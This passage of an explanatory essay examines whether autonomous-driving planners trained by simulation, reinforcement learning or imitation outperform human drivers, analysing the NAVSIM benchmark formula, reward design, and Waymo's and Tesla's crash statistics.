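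Other planners learn without any human paths to copy. DriveZero first trains a network, starting from random behaviour, in up to 196,608 simulated worlds at once. Recordings of real traffic supply the starting scenes, and the places the human driver reached serve as goals, but the network gets no reward for driving there as the human did. *TerraTransfer++* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes even these traces of human driving. Its simulator takes only the road map from real data, places cars on it at random and gives them random destinations. The cars covered 2.4 billion simulated kilometres (about 1.5 billion miles) in four days, more than 40 times the distance in the SHRP 2 study of human drivers.

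Both systems then return to imitation. In each, the network trained by trial and error takes exact positions as input, which a real car doesn't have, so a camera-based network learns to copy it. This second network imitates a machine instead of a human, but it can still perform worse than its teacher. On NAVSIM, DriveZero's camera-based network scored 94.8 and its teacher scored 95.8.

Some evidence suggests that the teacher also beats people. In nuPlan's closed-loop tests, it scored 0.5 to 4 points higher than a replay of the human's recorded drive when the other cars repeated their recorded movements. It led by 14 to 20 points when the other cars reacted, but that comparison is unfair to the human because a replay can't respond when another car does something new.

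### Do planners now beat people on NAVSIM?

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced the benchmark on which several planners now match or exceed the human score. A planner receives sensor data from a real street scene and commits to a path for the next four seconds. A simulator moves the car along that path while everyone else repeats their recorded movements. The score for each scene is

score = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

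The five parts measure different things.

- NC, for "no at-fault collisions", is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 0 if it hits another road user.
- DAC, drivable-area compliance, is 1 if the car stays on the road and 0 otherwise.
- EP, ego progress, is how far the car gets along its route, as a share of what a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed could safely manage.
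- TTC, time to collision, drops from 1 to 0 if the car ever comes too close to a collision, assuming it keeps its speed and direction.
- C, comfort, depends on how sharply the car accelerates and how suddenly its acceleration changes.

The recorded human drivers average 100% on NC, DAC and TTC, 99.9% on comfort and 87.5% on progress. Their score is therefore

1 × 1 × (5 × 87.5 + 5 × 100 + 2 × 99.9) / 12 = 94.8

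People lose 5.2 points in total, all but about 0.02 of them on progress. A system can therefore outscore people by more than about 0.02 points only by going further in four seconds.

| Driver | NC | DAC | TTC | Comfort | Progress | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 87.5 | 94.8 |
| DriveZero | 99.0 | 99.2 | 96.0 | 100 | 93.1 | 94.8 |
| DriveSTA | 99.2 | 99.2 | 96.8 | 100 | 92.9 | 95.1 |
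| DriveZero's teacher, given exact positions | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 99.0 | 91.5 | 95.8 |

*Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents DriveSTA, a planner that learns from human paths and from variations on them that score well in simulation. Its overall score is 95.14, slightly above the human score, but it does worse than people at avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping a safe margin. DriveZero similarly ties with people overall but does worse on safety. Larger training sets have since raised DriveZero to 95.3 and DriveSTA to 95.6, but both still make more progress than people and have more collisions.

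The formula lets higher progress offset a surprisingly large number of collisions. A planner that matched people on everything except progress, where it got DriveZero's 93.1, would score 97.1 overall. It could then hit another road user in 2.4% of scenes, scoring zero each time, and still tie with people at 94.8. On a test of 12,146 scenes, that would be about 290 collisions.

DriveZero's NC of 99.0 means it caused a collision in 1% to 2% of scenes, depending on how many of the collisions involved static objects. For DriveSTA the range is 0.8% to 1.6%. These figures are far too high to be crash rates for real driving, since the whole test covers about 13.5 hours of driving. The scenes are unusually difficult, the planner can't revise its plan for four seconds, and other road users don't move out of its way. The teacher's much better results also suggest that many of the collisions come from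 misperceiving the scene rather than from bad decisions.

The table gives only averages, and *S2Planner* (2026) warns against putting averages into the formula. Doing so for DriveSTA gives 94.2 instead of 95.1. A scene with a collision usually fails the time-to-collision test as well, so multiplying the averages counts the same failure twice. The human calculation avoids this problem because people have perfect scores on both multipliers.

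Those perfect scores don't show that people are safer than the planners, because the benchmark's creators removed every scene in which the human scored below 80%, mainly to get rid of errors in the data. A driver who hits a road user or leaves the road scores zero, one who hits a static object scores at most 50%, and one who fails the time-to-collision test scores at most 7/12, or 58%. The filter therefore removes any scene in which the human made one of these mistakes, but not scenes in which only a planner did.

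The progress score also isn't evidence that people drive badly. The benchmark ignores stop signs and traffic lights, so a driver who slows down for one may lose points. Planners can learn to avoid this loss. DriveSTA's training includes human paths sped up to cover in four seconds what the driver covered in five. DriveZero, DriveSTA and DrivoR also learn to predict the benchmark's subscores and use those predictions to choose a path, so they are partly trained to score well on the benchmark.

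Rao and colleagues measured how much higher than human driving a path could score. They made many smooth variations on each human path and kept the ones that passed strict safety checks. In 55% of the scenes where any variation passed, at least one scored higher than the human path. When the human path scored below 95, it almost always lost points only for progress.

### When the human drove badly

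Some of the recorded driving is bad. Lian and colleagues show one driver on the wrong side of the road in Singapore and another turning left against a traffic light in Las Vegas. To test whether reinforcement learning could improve on such driving, they took the test scenes where the human drivers scored lowest and had their method search for a better path, starting from the human one.

| Measure | Human | After correction |
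|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM score, scenes where the human scored below 85 | 82.3 | 83.9 |
| Progress in those scenes | 60.1 | 62.5 |
| NAVSIM v2 score, scenes where the human scored below 80 | 50.0 | 60.8 |
| Traffic-light compliance in those scenes | 70.4 | 77.5 |
| Lane keeping in those scenes | 46.2 | 66.5 |

The human drivers caused no collisions in the first set of scenes, so the 1.6-point gain there mostly reflects faster and smoother driving. The second version of the benchmark also checks traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping, and the 10.8-point gain there comes partly from fewer broken rules. More than a fifth of the corrected paths still failed the traffic-light check.

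These results show that a search guided by rewards can correct mistakes in a human demonstration, but not that a car can drive better than people by itself, because the search started from the path the human had driven. Lian and colleagues reported that when the search started from the path of a planner trained by imitation instead, it scored 91.2 on the first version of the benchmark, below the human average.

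### Longer drives

The planners that rival people on NAVSIM do much worse in closed-loop tests. On HUGSIM, DriveSTA completed 55% of its routes on average and DriveZero 54%. HUGSIM's reconstructed images differ from the images the planners were trained on, which probably accounts for some of the difficulty.

*Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mismatch in AlpaSim, another simulator built from real scenes. A run scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays at least four metres from its route. DrivoR, which scores 93.7 on NAVSIM, got zero in 217 of 433 scenes. The paper's own planner scores only 88.5 on NAVSIM but got zero in about 35 scenes. That planner had trained in AlpaSim, though on different scenes, and DrivoR had not trained there.

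The planner adapts openpilot, an existing driver-assistance model. It drove in the simulator, and whenever it strayed, a program with access to the map showed it how to steer back. This practice produced most of the improvement over training on human recordings alone. An earlier version got worse when it was also trained to directly imitate the human drivers in the training scenes. Once a car has left the human's path, the recording shows what to do at a different place and time.

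### Where human judgment comes back

People can recognise a bad outcome without knowing how to avoid it. A passenger who has never driven can say that hitting a pedestrian is bad, and an engineer can turn that into a training penalty. Human judgment limits a system much less when people list bad outcomes than when they demonstrate what to do. But someone still has to decide which outcomes to list and how much each one matters.

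DriveZero's designers chose this reward for each step:

reward = penalty for a serious event + (if the run continues) [bonus for reaching the goal + (q₁ × q₂ × … × q₆) / 110]

Each q is a score between 0 and 1 for some aspect of safety, legality or comfort. A run has 110 steps, so perfect driving earns at most 1 point in total from these scores. The scores are multiplied, so a zero on any of them cancels the others for that step. Xiong and colleagues add their terms instead, so good progress can make up for poor comfort. The physics of driving doesn't determine which method is right.

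Xiong and colleagues also give each simulated car its own weights, drawn at random from ranges they chose. The policy receives these weights as input, so it learns a range of driving styles, and someone then has to choose which one to use on the road. DrivoR allows a similar choice after training. Kirby and colleagues suggest that one user might put safety and comfort first while another accepts a rougher ride to arrive sooner.

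The weight on a rare and terrible event is especially hard to set. Suppose that slowing down beside a parked bus adds three seconds to a trip, and that in one pass in a million this prevents the car from hitting a child. If the reward subtracts 1 point for each second, slowing down increases the expected reward only if the penalty for hitting the child is more than 3 million points. With a penalty of 1 million, the policy with the highest expected reward drives past at full speed, and more training would only make the car do so more reliably. Most human drivers have the same bad habit, but the car would develop it without any training on human driving.

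NAVSIM gives a score of zero to any collision with a road user, whether the planner hits a pedestrian at 40 miles an hour or nudges another car at 4. Training on this score doesn't reward a planner for making unavoidable collisions less severe, although a lower impact speed could save a life.

Some benchmarks also build human behaviour into their rules. As *MORE* (2026) explains, the second version of NAVSIM drops a penalty in any scene where the human driver broke the same rule. This filter can avoid penalising a planner for an error in the map or for crossing a line to get round an obstacle. But if the human ran a red light, the planner can run it too without a penalty.

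A designer's choices can affect safety in less obvious ways. Gao and colleagues' simulator penalised slow driving, so they sometimes corrected the planner to speed up but never to slow down. They later examined 35 collisions for which they knew when the human driver had reached the same place. In 31 of them, the planner had arrived earlier, by a median of two seconds. Gao and colleagues think their speed rules may have contributed, but they didn't test this separately.

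Silver and Sutton accept that people have to choose the goal. In one of their examples, a user asks for help getting fitter, and the system builds a reward from measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's feedback can then correct the choice of measurements. This works for fitness because mistakes show up gradually and do little harm. A carmaker can't rely on this kind of correction, because it would learn that it had set a penalty too low only after cars had crashed.

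A well-chosen penalty also has no effect if the simulator never produces the event it penalizes. Rowe and colleagues' simulator represents cars and people as plain boxes and has no debris, bad weather or difficult light. Pedestrians in both their simulator and DriveZero's only repeat recorded movements. A child therefore runs out from behind a parked bus only if one did so in a recording, and without such a child the policy gains nothing by slowing down near the bus.

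## Are driverless cars safer than people, and did their training make them so?

Public roads have debris, bad weather and children who appear unexpectedly, which training simulators mostly lack, so a crash record tests more of a car's ability than a benchmark score does. To calculate a crash rate, we also need the cars' mileage. Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that volunteers its mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*, so most of the evidence about driverless cars is about Waymo.

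### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, including about 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. Waymo compares its crash count with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance on surface streets in the same areas.

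| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Expected from people | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% |

The crash counts are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. They cover crashes in which something touched a Waymo car that wasn't parked, whoever was at fault.

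The human injury rate includes the correction described earlier, which assumes that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. Without it, the human rate would be 2.56 per million miles and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The other two human rates have no such correction, so they are more likely to be too low than too high.

Waymo's cars sometimes travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. This probably explains little of the difference, because airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes. The benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the comparison could be biased for or against Waymo, depending on when the taxis are busiest.

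### What three crashes can show

The most impressive figure in the table, the 95% reduction in serious injuries, is based on only three crashes. Waymo's percentages for individual cities imply that two happened in San Francisco and one in Phoenix.

A count of three could easily have been one or six by chance. The usual way to allow for this is an exact Poisson interval, which gives the range of long-run averages that are reasonably compatible with the count. For three crashes, the 95% interval runs from 0.62 to 8.77. Dividing by 271.3 million miles gives 0.002 to 0.032 crashes per million miles, and comparing the same range with the 58 expected crashes gives

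reduction = 1 − 8.77/58 to 1 − 0.62/58 ≈ 85% to 99%

The advantage is large even at the pessimistic end of the interval, but the interval accounts only for chance. The count could also change, because Waymo includes a crash in this category only after a police report confirms its severity, and marks the crash as unknown if it can't get the report in time. If three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall to 90%.

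The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo doesn't report them separately because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. The serious-injury category includes deaths, so at most three of the crashes in it were fatal. At the national rate of 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 3.4 deaths over the same distance. Even if Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crashes, the 95% interval would extend to 3.69 deaths, or 1.36 per 100 million miles, slightly above the national rate.

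If Waymo's true death rate were half the national rate, it would typically need to drive about 1.3 billion miles, nearly five times its current total, before the interval around its estimated rate excluded the national one. This estimate is rough because the national rate includes motorways, lorries and motorcycles. Still, a fleet can have a convincing record on injuries long before it has one on deaths.

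### Crashes from behind

The improvement varies a lot by type of crash. These are the figures for crashes with any injury.

| Type of crash | Expected from people | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle alone | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% |
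| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. Without them, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be 89%. Waymo has 41% fewer front-to-rear crashes severe enough to deploy an airbag than expected from human drivers.

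Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault or, in this comparison, which vehicle was in front. A car that constantly monitors the road should seldom run into the one ahead, so many of these crashes probably involve a person driving into the back of a Waymo. The Waymo has little control over that, though it may sometimes contribute by braking where the driver behind doesn't expect it. Training on human driving could help, because drivers can more easily anticipate a car that brakes where people usually do.

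### An independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied the question separately, using federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed hundreds of duplicate records, as well as incidents that happened off public roads, happened with the automation switched off, or weren't really crashes. This left 736 crashes involving several companies (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

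The researchers then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They counted any crash in which an airbag opened as reportable, but not a crash after which someone complained of pain but left the scene. They judged only 22% of the crashes reportable, including 64 in which a Waymo car was driving itself with nobody behind the wheel.

Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Waymo's rate is 68% lower, with a Poisson interval of 60% to 76% based on the 64 crashes. Injury crashes were 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

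The result depends partly on the researchers' judgment about which crashes people would report. But people would have had about 203 crashes over 50 million miles, so Waymo's record would be as bad as theirs only if the researchers had wrongly excluded nearly 140 Waymo crashes. Drivers also fail to report many crashes that they should, so the true difference may be larger than 68%.

The two analyses disagree more about individual cities.

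| City | IIHS, police-reportable crashes | Waymo, injury crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 71% fewer | 65% fewer |
| San Francisco | 35% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Austin | 4% more | 84% fewer |

The IIHS study covered little driving in Austin, so chance could explain much of the gap there. The gap in San Francisco is harder to explain. The studies cover different years and kinds of crash, and Waymo weights its benchmark towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, which could greatly affect the result in a city with very uneven traffic. The overall advantage is better established than its size in any one city.

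IIHS obtained the crash reports and mileage from the companies, so its study is an independent analysis of company data. Its researchers criticised the federal reporting system for not requiring companies to disclose mileage. The study includes 50 police-reportable crashes involving cars from Cruise, a former Waymo competitor, but without mileage in the federal data, nobody can use it to tell whether that is a good or a bad record. NHTSA designed the system to find defects and enforce recalls, and IIHS considers it inadequate for monitoring a large expansion of driverless cars.

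### Failures that the crash rate misses

A car can behave dangerously without hitting anything. In autumn 2025, the Austin school district recorded Waymo cars illegally passing school buses stopped for children at least 19 times. Waymo recalled its software that December, but the district recorded more violations afterwards, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation. No child was hurt, so these incidents don't affect Waymo's injury rate.

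When a person drives past a stopped school bus, it is usually an individual lapse in which they fail to notice the bus or its lights. Waymo's cars run the same software, so if one car misreads a stopped bus, the others are likely to do the same. But once the company finds a correction that works, it also reaches every car.

Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to NHTSA asking it to collect reports of such incidents, along with traffic violations, sudden stops and interference with emergency services (Senator Markey's office, 2026). They cited a news report that five Waymo cars had blocked first responders during a shooting.

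On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before the impact, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. An impact at 6 miles an hour carries less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14.

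NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough for a street near a school at drop-off time. Waymo's comparison doesn't address that, because it starts with the human driver already travelling at the car's speed. A careful parent might have driven past the double-parked SUV at 10 miles an hour and stopped in time.

### Against a driver who never looks away

NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict", is Waymo's name for the always-attentive model driver described earlier. Before Waymo releases software, it compares the software with NIEON in simulated emergencies caused by other road users. Kusano and colleagues explain that the software has to match or beat NIEON across groups of similar scenarios, but not in every scenario. The test doesn't weight scenarios by how often they occur, so the results don't predict a crash rate.

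In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) tested both drivers on reconstructions of fatal crashes from a ten-year period in Chandler, Arizona. In each of the 16 conflicts, the simulated driver had to respond to someone else's dangerous move.

| Result | Waymo | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 12 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk | 93% | 84% |

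Waymo's software also had the lower injury risk in every case. This is the most direct evidence that a driverless car can respond better than a person at their best. But the difference was only two collisions in 16, the crashes were simulated, and all four researchers worked at Waymo.

The comparison also covers only the response to an emergency. Scanlon and colleagues explain that the NIEON driver starts with whatever the Waymo car was doing before the conflict began, including its speed and position. This makes the comparison of responses fair, but it doesn't count emergencies the human model would have avoided. Experienced drivers do much of their safe driving at that earlier stage, for example by slowing down near a school.

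A newer model, which Waymo calls ReD (short for Reference Driver), addresses part of this problem. Waymo says it can represent a driver who anticipates trouble as well as one who reacts to it. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes the research behind it. The model repeats its calculations throughout a simulated drive.

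1. It estimates the distance and speed of another car from how large the car looks and how quickly it appears to grow. It can't detect growth below a certain rate.
2. It predicts several paths the other car might take, favouring those that obey traffic rules unless the car has already begun to break them.
3. It adds up evidence that its current plan is turning out badly.
4. Once the evidence reaches a threshold, it considers a limited number of new plans and chooses the one it expects to work best. A good plan avoids collisions, keeps a safe margin, stays in lane, and doesn't need harsh braking or steering.
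5. It carries out the plan with human limitations, such as the 0.2 seconds needed to move a foot between pedals.

The first step explains one of the visual errors that nearly all people share. For a car of width W at distance d, closing at speed v, the apparent growth is roughly

growth rate ≈ W × v / d²

At twice the distance, a car ahead appears to grow only a quarter as fast for the same closing speed. A driver may therefore not notice that a distant car is slowing down, even while looking straight at it.

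In one simulation, the model followed another car at about 34 miles an hour with a gap of 1.5 seconds. When the car in front braked hard, the model took 0.6 seconds to perceive it, another 0.6 seconds to abandon its plan, and 0.2 seconds to switch pedals. The total of 1.4 seconds is the whole response time of a driver who was paying attention. The distracted driver's delay in the phone case was nearly the same length, but it came on top of a normal response time.

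Schumann and colleagues compared the model with people in driving simulators. In one test, an oncoming car drifted towards the participant at a shallow angle, with no obvious way to escape. Most participants crashed, and the model crashed in 82% of runs. When the researchers let the model evaluate ten times as many plans, it crashed in 52%. People therefore seem to be limited by how much planning they can do under pressure, and a fast computer could partly overcome that limit.

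Schumann and colleagues tuned the model by hand to match people in two kinds of emergency, then tested it without further tuning in a third. But when the oncoming car only partly entered the lane, the model typically steered at least half a second later than people did. It also assumes that the other car won't react. Waymo's announcement of ReD includes no results comparing Waymo's cars with the model, so the 16 reconstructed conflicts remain the main comparison with an ideal driver.

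Nobody can calculate a real crash rate for NIEON, because nobody records how many miles people drive while fully attentive. The naturalistic data give a very rough idea. If removing distraction, speeding and impairment would eliminate 34%, 25% and 7% of crashes, and the effects multiply, the remaining share is

0.66 × 0.75 × 0.93 ≈ 0.46

Attentive, sober drivers who don't speed would then have about 54% fewer crashes than average, compared with Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes. This suggests that Waymo is also safer than careful drivers, but the two figures cover different crashes. Impairment plays a larger part in severe crashes, so careful drivers might have far fewer serious injuries than the 54% figure suggests.

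### What Waymo's cars learned from

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* says that the company used to rely heavily on "high-quality manual driving data" from human drivers, but that its driverless miles now far outnumber its manual ones. One large model underlies the driving software, a simulator and a critic that evaluates driving. The company first trains large versions of all three, then trains smaller, faster versions to reproduce what the large ones do.

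The driver improves through reinforcement learning in the simulator, where the critic helps supply rewards and penalties. It also learns on the road, over a longer cycle.

1. The critic searches recordings of driverless trips for poor driving.
2. Waymo generates better alternatives for those situations and adds them to the training data.
3. The revised driver tries the situations again in simulation, and the critic checks whether the problem is gone.
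4. Waymo releases the new software if it passes the company's safety review.

The second step resembles the refined takeovers described earlier, in which software learned from an improved version of what had happened. But in Waymo's case, the machine did the original driving.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* describes a separate AI-based validation layer that checks every path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws before the car follows it. The cars also use detailed maps, cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A car can send a remote worker a request for advice when a situation is unclear.

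Each of these parts could help the car exceed human safety, and they weaken different premises of the ceiling argument.

| Part of the system | How it could make the car safer | Premise it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning in simulation | The car learns from simulated collisions | Source |
| Driverless miles | The car learns from situations its own driving creates | Source |
| Critic | Training corrects driving that a recording would present as normal | Source or Quality, depending on how the critic learned |
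| Validation layer | The car rejects a dangerous path even if the driver learned it from people | Transmission |
| Sensors, maps and constant attention | The car sees more than people do and never gets tired | Execution |

The critic is the most ambiguous of these, because Waymo says that it detects unsafe, illegal and uncomfortable driving but doesn't say how it learned to. If people labelled its training examples, the driver also learns from human judgment through the critic.

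Waymo's use of high-quality manual driving also complicates the comparison with people. The ceiling claim is about the people who supplied the data, but the crash benchmark covers everyone who drives in the same cities. If Waymo's demonstrators were much more careful than average, a system that mostly copied them could beat the benchmark without being safer than any of them. They would have to be exceptionally good for copying alone to explain an 82% reduction, but Waymo's published comparison doesn't include a crash rate for its own human drivers.

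### Could better eyes explain the gains?

Vehicle age explains very little of Waymo's safety record, although its cars are newer than most and newer cars have better safety equipment. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo reports that claims for bodily injury were 92% lower than for human drivers overall and 90% lower than for people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

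Constant attention and better perception probably explain more. Single-vehicle crashes often involve a driver who is asleep, drunk or driving too fast, and Waymo has almost eliminated them. But Mueller and colleagues estimated that perfect perception and never being incapacitated would alone prevent only about a third of crashes. If that is roughly right, more than half of Waymo's 82% reduction must come from other things, such as better decisions.

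The comparison is loose, because Mueller and colleagues imagined every car driving itself and studied a different set of crashes. Even if better decisions account for most of the gain, training may not have produced them. Waymo designs its cars to follow the speed limit, and the validation layer checks their plans against traffic laws. Engineers could impose both constraints on a policy trained only on human driving.

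### Tesla's cameras and copied drivers

Tesla is the obvious comparison because it has relied more on human driving. Version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software learned to plan paths from selected clips of customers driving well. Its cars use cameras but not lidar, and Elon Musk has long argued that they don't need detailed local maps.

Tesla says that customers' cars are far safer with this software than average cars are without it. Reuters examined those claims in a May 2026 investigation, republished by Carrier Management (2026). Tesla had claimed that its cars travelled ten times as far between crashes as the average driver. But for its own cars it had counted only crashes in which an airbag opened, while for the average driver it had counted all crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, which are often milder. When Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, used airbag crashes for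 both, the factor fell to about three.

Several other problems remain in that factor of three.

- The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle is 12.8 years old.
- Customers use the software mostly on highways, where crashes per mile are rarer.
- Drivers can switch it off when traffic gets difficult, and often do so with systems of this kind.
- Tesla counts a crash only if the software was on within the previous five seconds, while federal reporting rules use 30 seconds.

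Most importantly, a person supervises the car throughout. The figures compare average drivers with drivers who have the software's help, so we can't tell from them what the software would do alone.

Tesla's robotaxis provide a more direct test. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, counted 43 robotaxi crashes in federal filings from July 2025 to September 2026. A safety monitor was in the car for 19 of them. The other 24 happened during nearly 2 million driverless miles, or about 12 per million miles.

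That rate isn't directly comparable to Waymo's much lower 1.28, because the two count different things. Many of Tesla's crashes were trivial. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes one crash in which the company's new Cybercab hit a pothole at 5 miles an hour and another in which a car hit it in a parking lot. A person was supervising the car in four of the eight Cybercab crashes.

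If 22% of Tesla's driverless crashes were serious enough to report to the police, the share that IIHS found for the industry, Tesla would have had about five such crashes, or 2.6 per million miles, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 5.8. The interval includes both Waymo's rate and the human rate in the IIHS study. The true share may also be higher than 22%, because NHTSA has since stopped requiring companies to report many minor incidents.

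The injury figures look more favourable. Motorhead mentions one driverless crash that injured someone, whereas Waymo's benchmark for Austin implies that human drivers would have had six or seven injury crashes over the same distance. But 2 million miles, less than 1% of Waymo's total, is too short a distance to give much support to either the newsletter's headline or the opposite conclusion.

The descriptions of Tesla's driving are more worrying than its crash counts. Former employees who reviewed video of cars running the customer software told Reuters that the cars regularly exceeded the speed limit and sometimes failed to stop for school buses. One described a car doing 60 in a 25-mile-an-hour zone. They said engineers treated speeding as a low priority. A system that copies human drivers would be expected to speed, but Tesla also introduced a mode for more aggressive driving, so some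 of the speeding reflects a product decision.

### Why the comparison can't settle it

Waymo's cars have learned more from simulation and their own experience, while Tesla's have mostly copied people. The companies also differ in nearly everything else, so the difference in training may not be why Waymo's cars are safer.

| Difference | Waymo | Tesla robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Human influence on training | Manual driving at first, now mainly its own miles and simulation | Selected customer driving, plus workers who label good and bad driving |
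| Sensors | Cameras, lidar and radar | Cameras |
| Local preparation | Detailed maps of each city | Staff filmed and labelled the Austin service area |
| Remote workers | Advise the car | Sometimes drive it |
| Driverless miles | 271 million by June 2026 | Nearly 2 million by September 2026 |

Some of the contrasts are also smaller than the companies describe. According to the employees who spoke to Reuters, Tesla did extensive local mapping before its Austin launch and trained the software on particular streets. A remote worker was driving in five of Tesla's 43 robotaxi crashes, so those crashes are weak evidence of what the software had learned.

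The problem can be put as an equation. If each difference changes the crash rate by some factor, then

log(Tesla's rate / Waymo's rate) = training effect + sensor effect + map effect + … 

Even complete and accurate crash records for both companies would show only their overall crash rates, not how much the training, sensors and other parts of each system contributed. If Waymo's software had been trained by imitation alone, the sensors and validation layer might still have brought its cars to the same crash rate, or the rate might have been much worse.

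Isolating the effect of training requires comparing two driving policies in the same car on the same roads. Waymo researchers did this in simulation in 2022 and found that adding reinforcement learning to imitation cut failures in the hardest scenes by more than 38%. This is evidence that outcome-based training helps, but it can't be converted into injuries per mile, because the hardest scenes are a small part of driving.

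Waymo could in principle run the experiment on the road by randomly assigning two versions of its software to otherwise identical cars. Suppose one version causes injury crashes at the current rate of 0.67 per million miles, and the other causes 38% fewer. Each version would need to drive about 134 million miles to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That total is roughly as many miles as Waymo has driven so far without a human driver. Waymo would also have to keep putting passengers in cars running the version it expected to be worse.

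## Can people judge driving better than they drive?

Crash records take hundreds of millions of miles to build up, so developers who want feedback sooner can ask people to rate clips of driving. A policy trained on those ratings could become safer than its raters if people recognise good driving more reliably than they drive well. That possibility conflicts with the ceiling argument's Quality premise, which is that the driving people rate highly is no safer than their own driving.

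### A rested rater with a replay button

A driver has a second or two to respond to a stopped van, and may be tired or reading a message. Someone rating a recording of the same moment sits at a desk and can replay it as often as necessary. Xu and colleagues told Waymo's raters to watch the whole scene first, then find the earliest frame in which the danger was visible and write down why they chose it. A computer model proposed up to 64 paths, the researchers narrowed these to a dozen or fewer, and the raters picked three to score, so they didn't have to think of a good response themselves.

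These advantages help most with lapses. Someone who sometimes brakes late because they are looking at a phone can still see that the car in a clip braked late. The advantages help less with shared habits, because a rater who always follows one second behind the car in front may see nothing wrong when the car in a clip does the same.

Knowing how a scene ended can also mislead a rater. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked bus on one pass in 1,000. Waymo's scale deducts a point for needless braking, and a rater who has seen that no child appears may deduct it from a car that slowed down. If every rater did this, the cautious car would average about 9 out of 10. A car that never slowed would get 10 on 999 passes and at worst 0 on the other, an average of at least 9.99, so the car that hits the child would be rated higher. A good rater judges each path by what the driver could have known,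 but this is difficult once the rater has seen the outcome.

Recordings leave out context as well. A driver may slow down because the car skidded on the previous bend, before the clip began.

### How people want to be driven

In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (2018), Basu, Yang and colleagues compared how people drive with how they like to be driven. Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile course in a simulator. They later rode as passengers through parts of it in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the steering so participants wouldn't recognise their own driving.

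On average, participants preferred a more defensive driving style than their own, though most thought it was their own. On each task, 80% to 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to theirs, but 46% to 67% were wrong about which style that was. The style they preferred had a correlation of 0.86 with the style they thought was theirs, which had a correlation of only 0.40 with their actual style.

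Copying these students' driving would produce a more aggressive car than asking them which ride they liked. This is weak evidence against the Quality premise, because the difference was clear on only two of the four tasks. On another task, which involved changing lanes around a slowing car, participants on average chose a more aggressive style than their own. One of them, shown a recording of their own driving, complained that the car had left a lot of room, "more than I would have probably". The simulator also didn't move, which makes speed harder to feel, and a preference for larger gaps doesn't show that there would be fewer crashes.

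### Most drivers think they are above the median

In 1981 the psychologist Ola Svenson asked people to compare their driving with that of the other participants. Most rated themselves safer and more skilful than the median. No more than half of a group can be above its median, although more than half can be above its mean if a few terrible drivers pull the mean down. *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers* (Koppel, Andersson and colleagues, 2023) reports a close replication with 1,203 people that found the same result.

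Part of the explanation may be that drivers disagree about what good driving is. Participants in Roy and Liersch's experiments (*I am a better driver than you think*) expected other people to rate them lower than they rated themselves, apparently because they knew they were using their own definition of driving ability. They expected more agreement about less ambiguous skills. A developer who only asks raters which of two clips shows better driving has the same problem, since one rater may reward smoothness and another caution. Waymo's list of faults to deduct for leaves less room for such disagreement.

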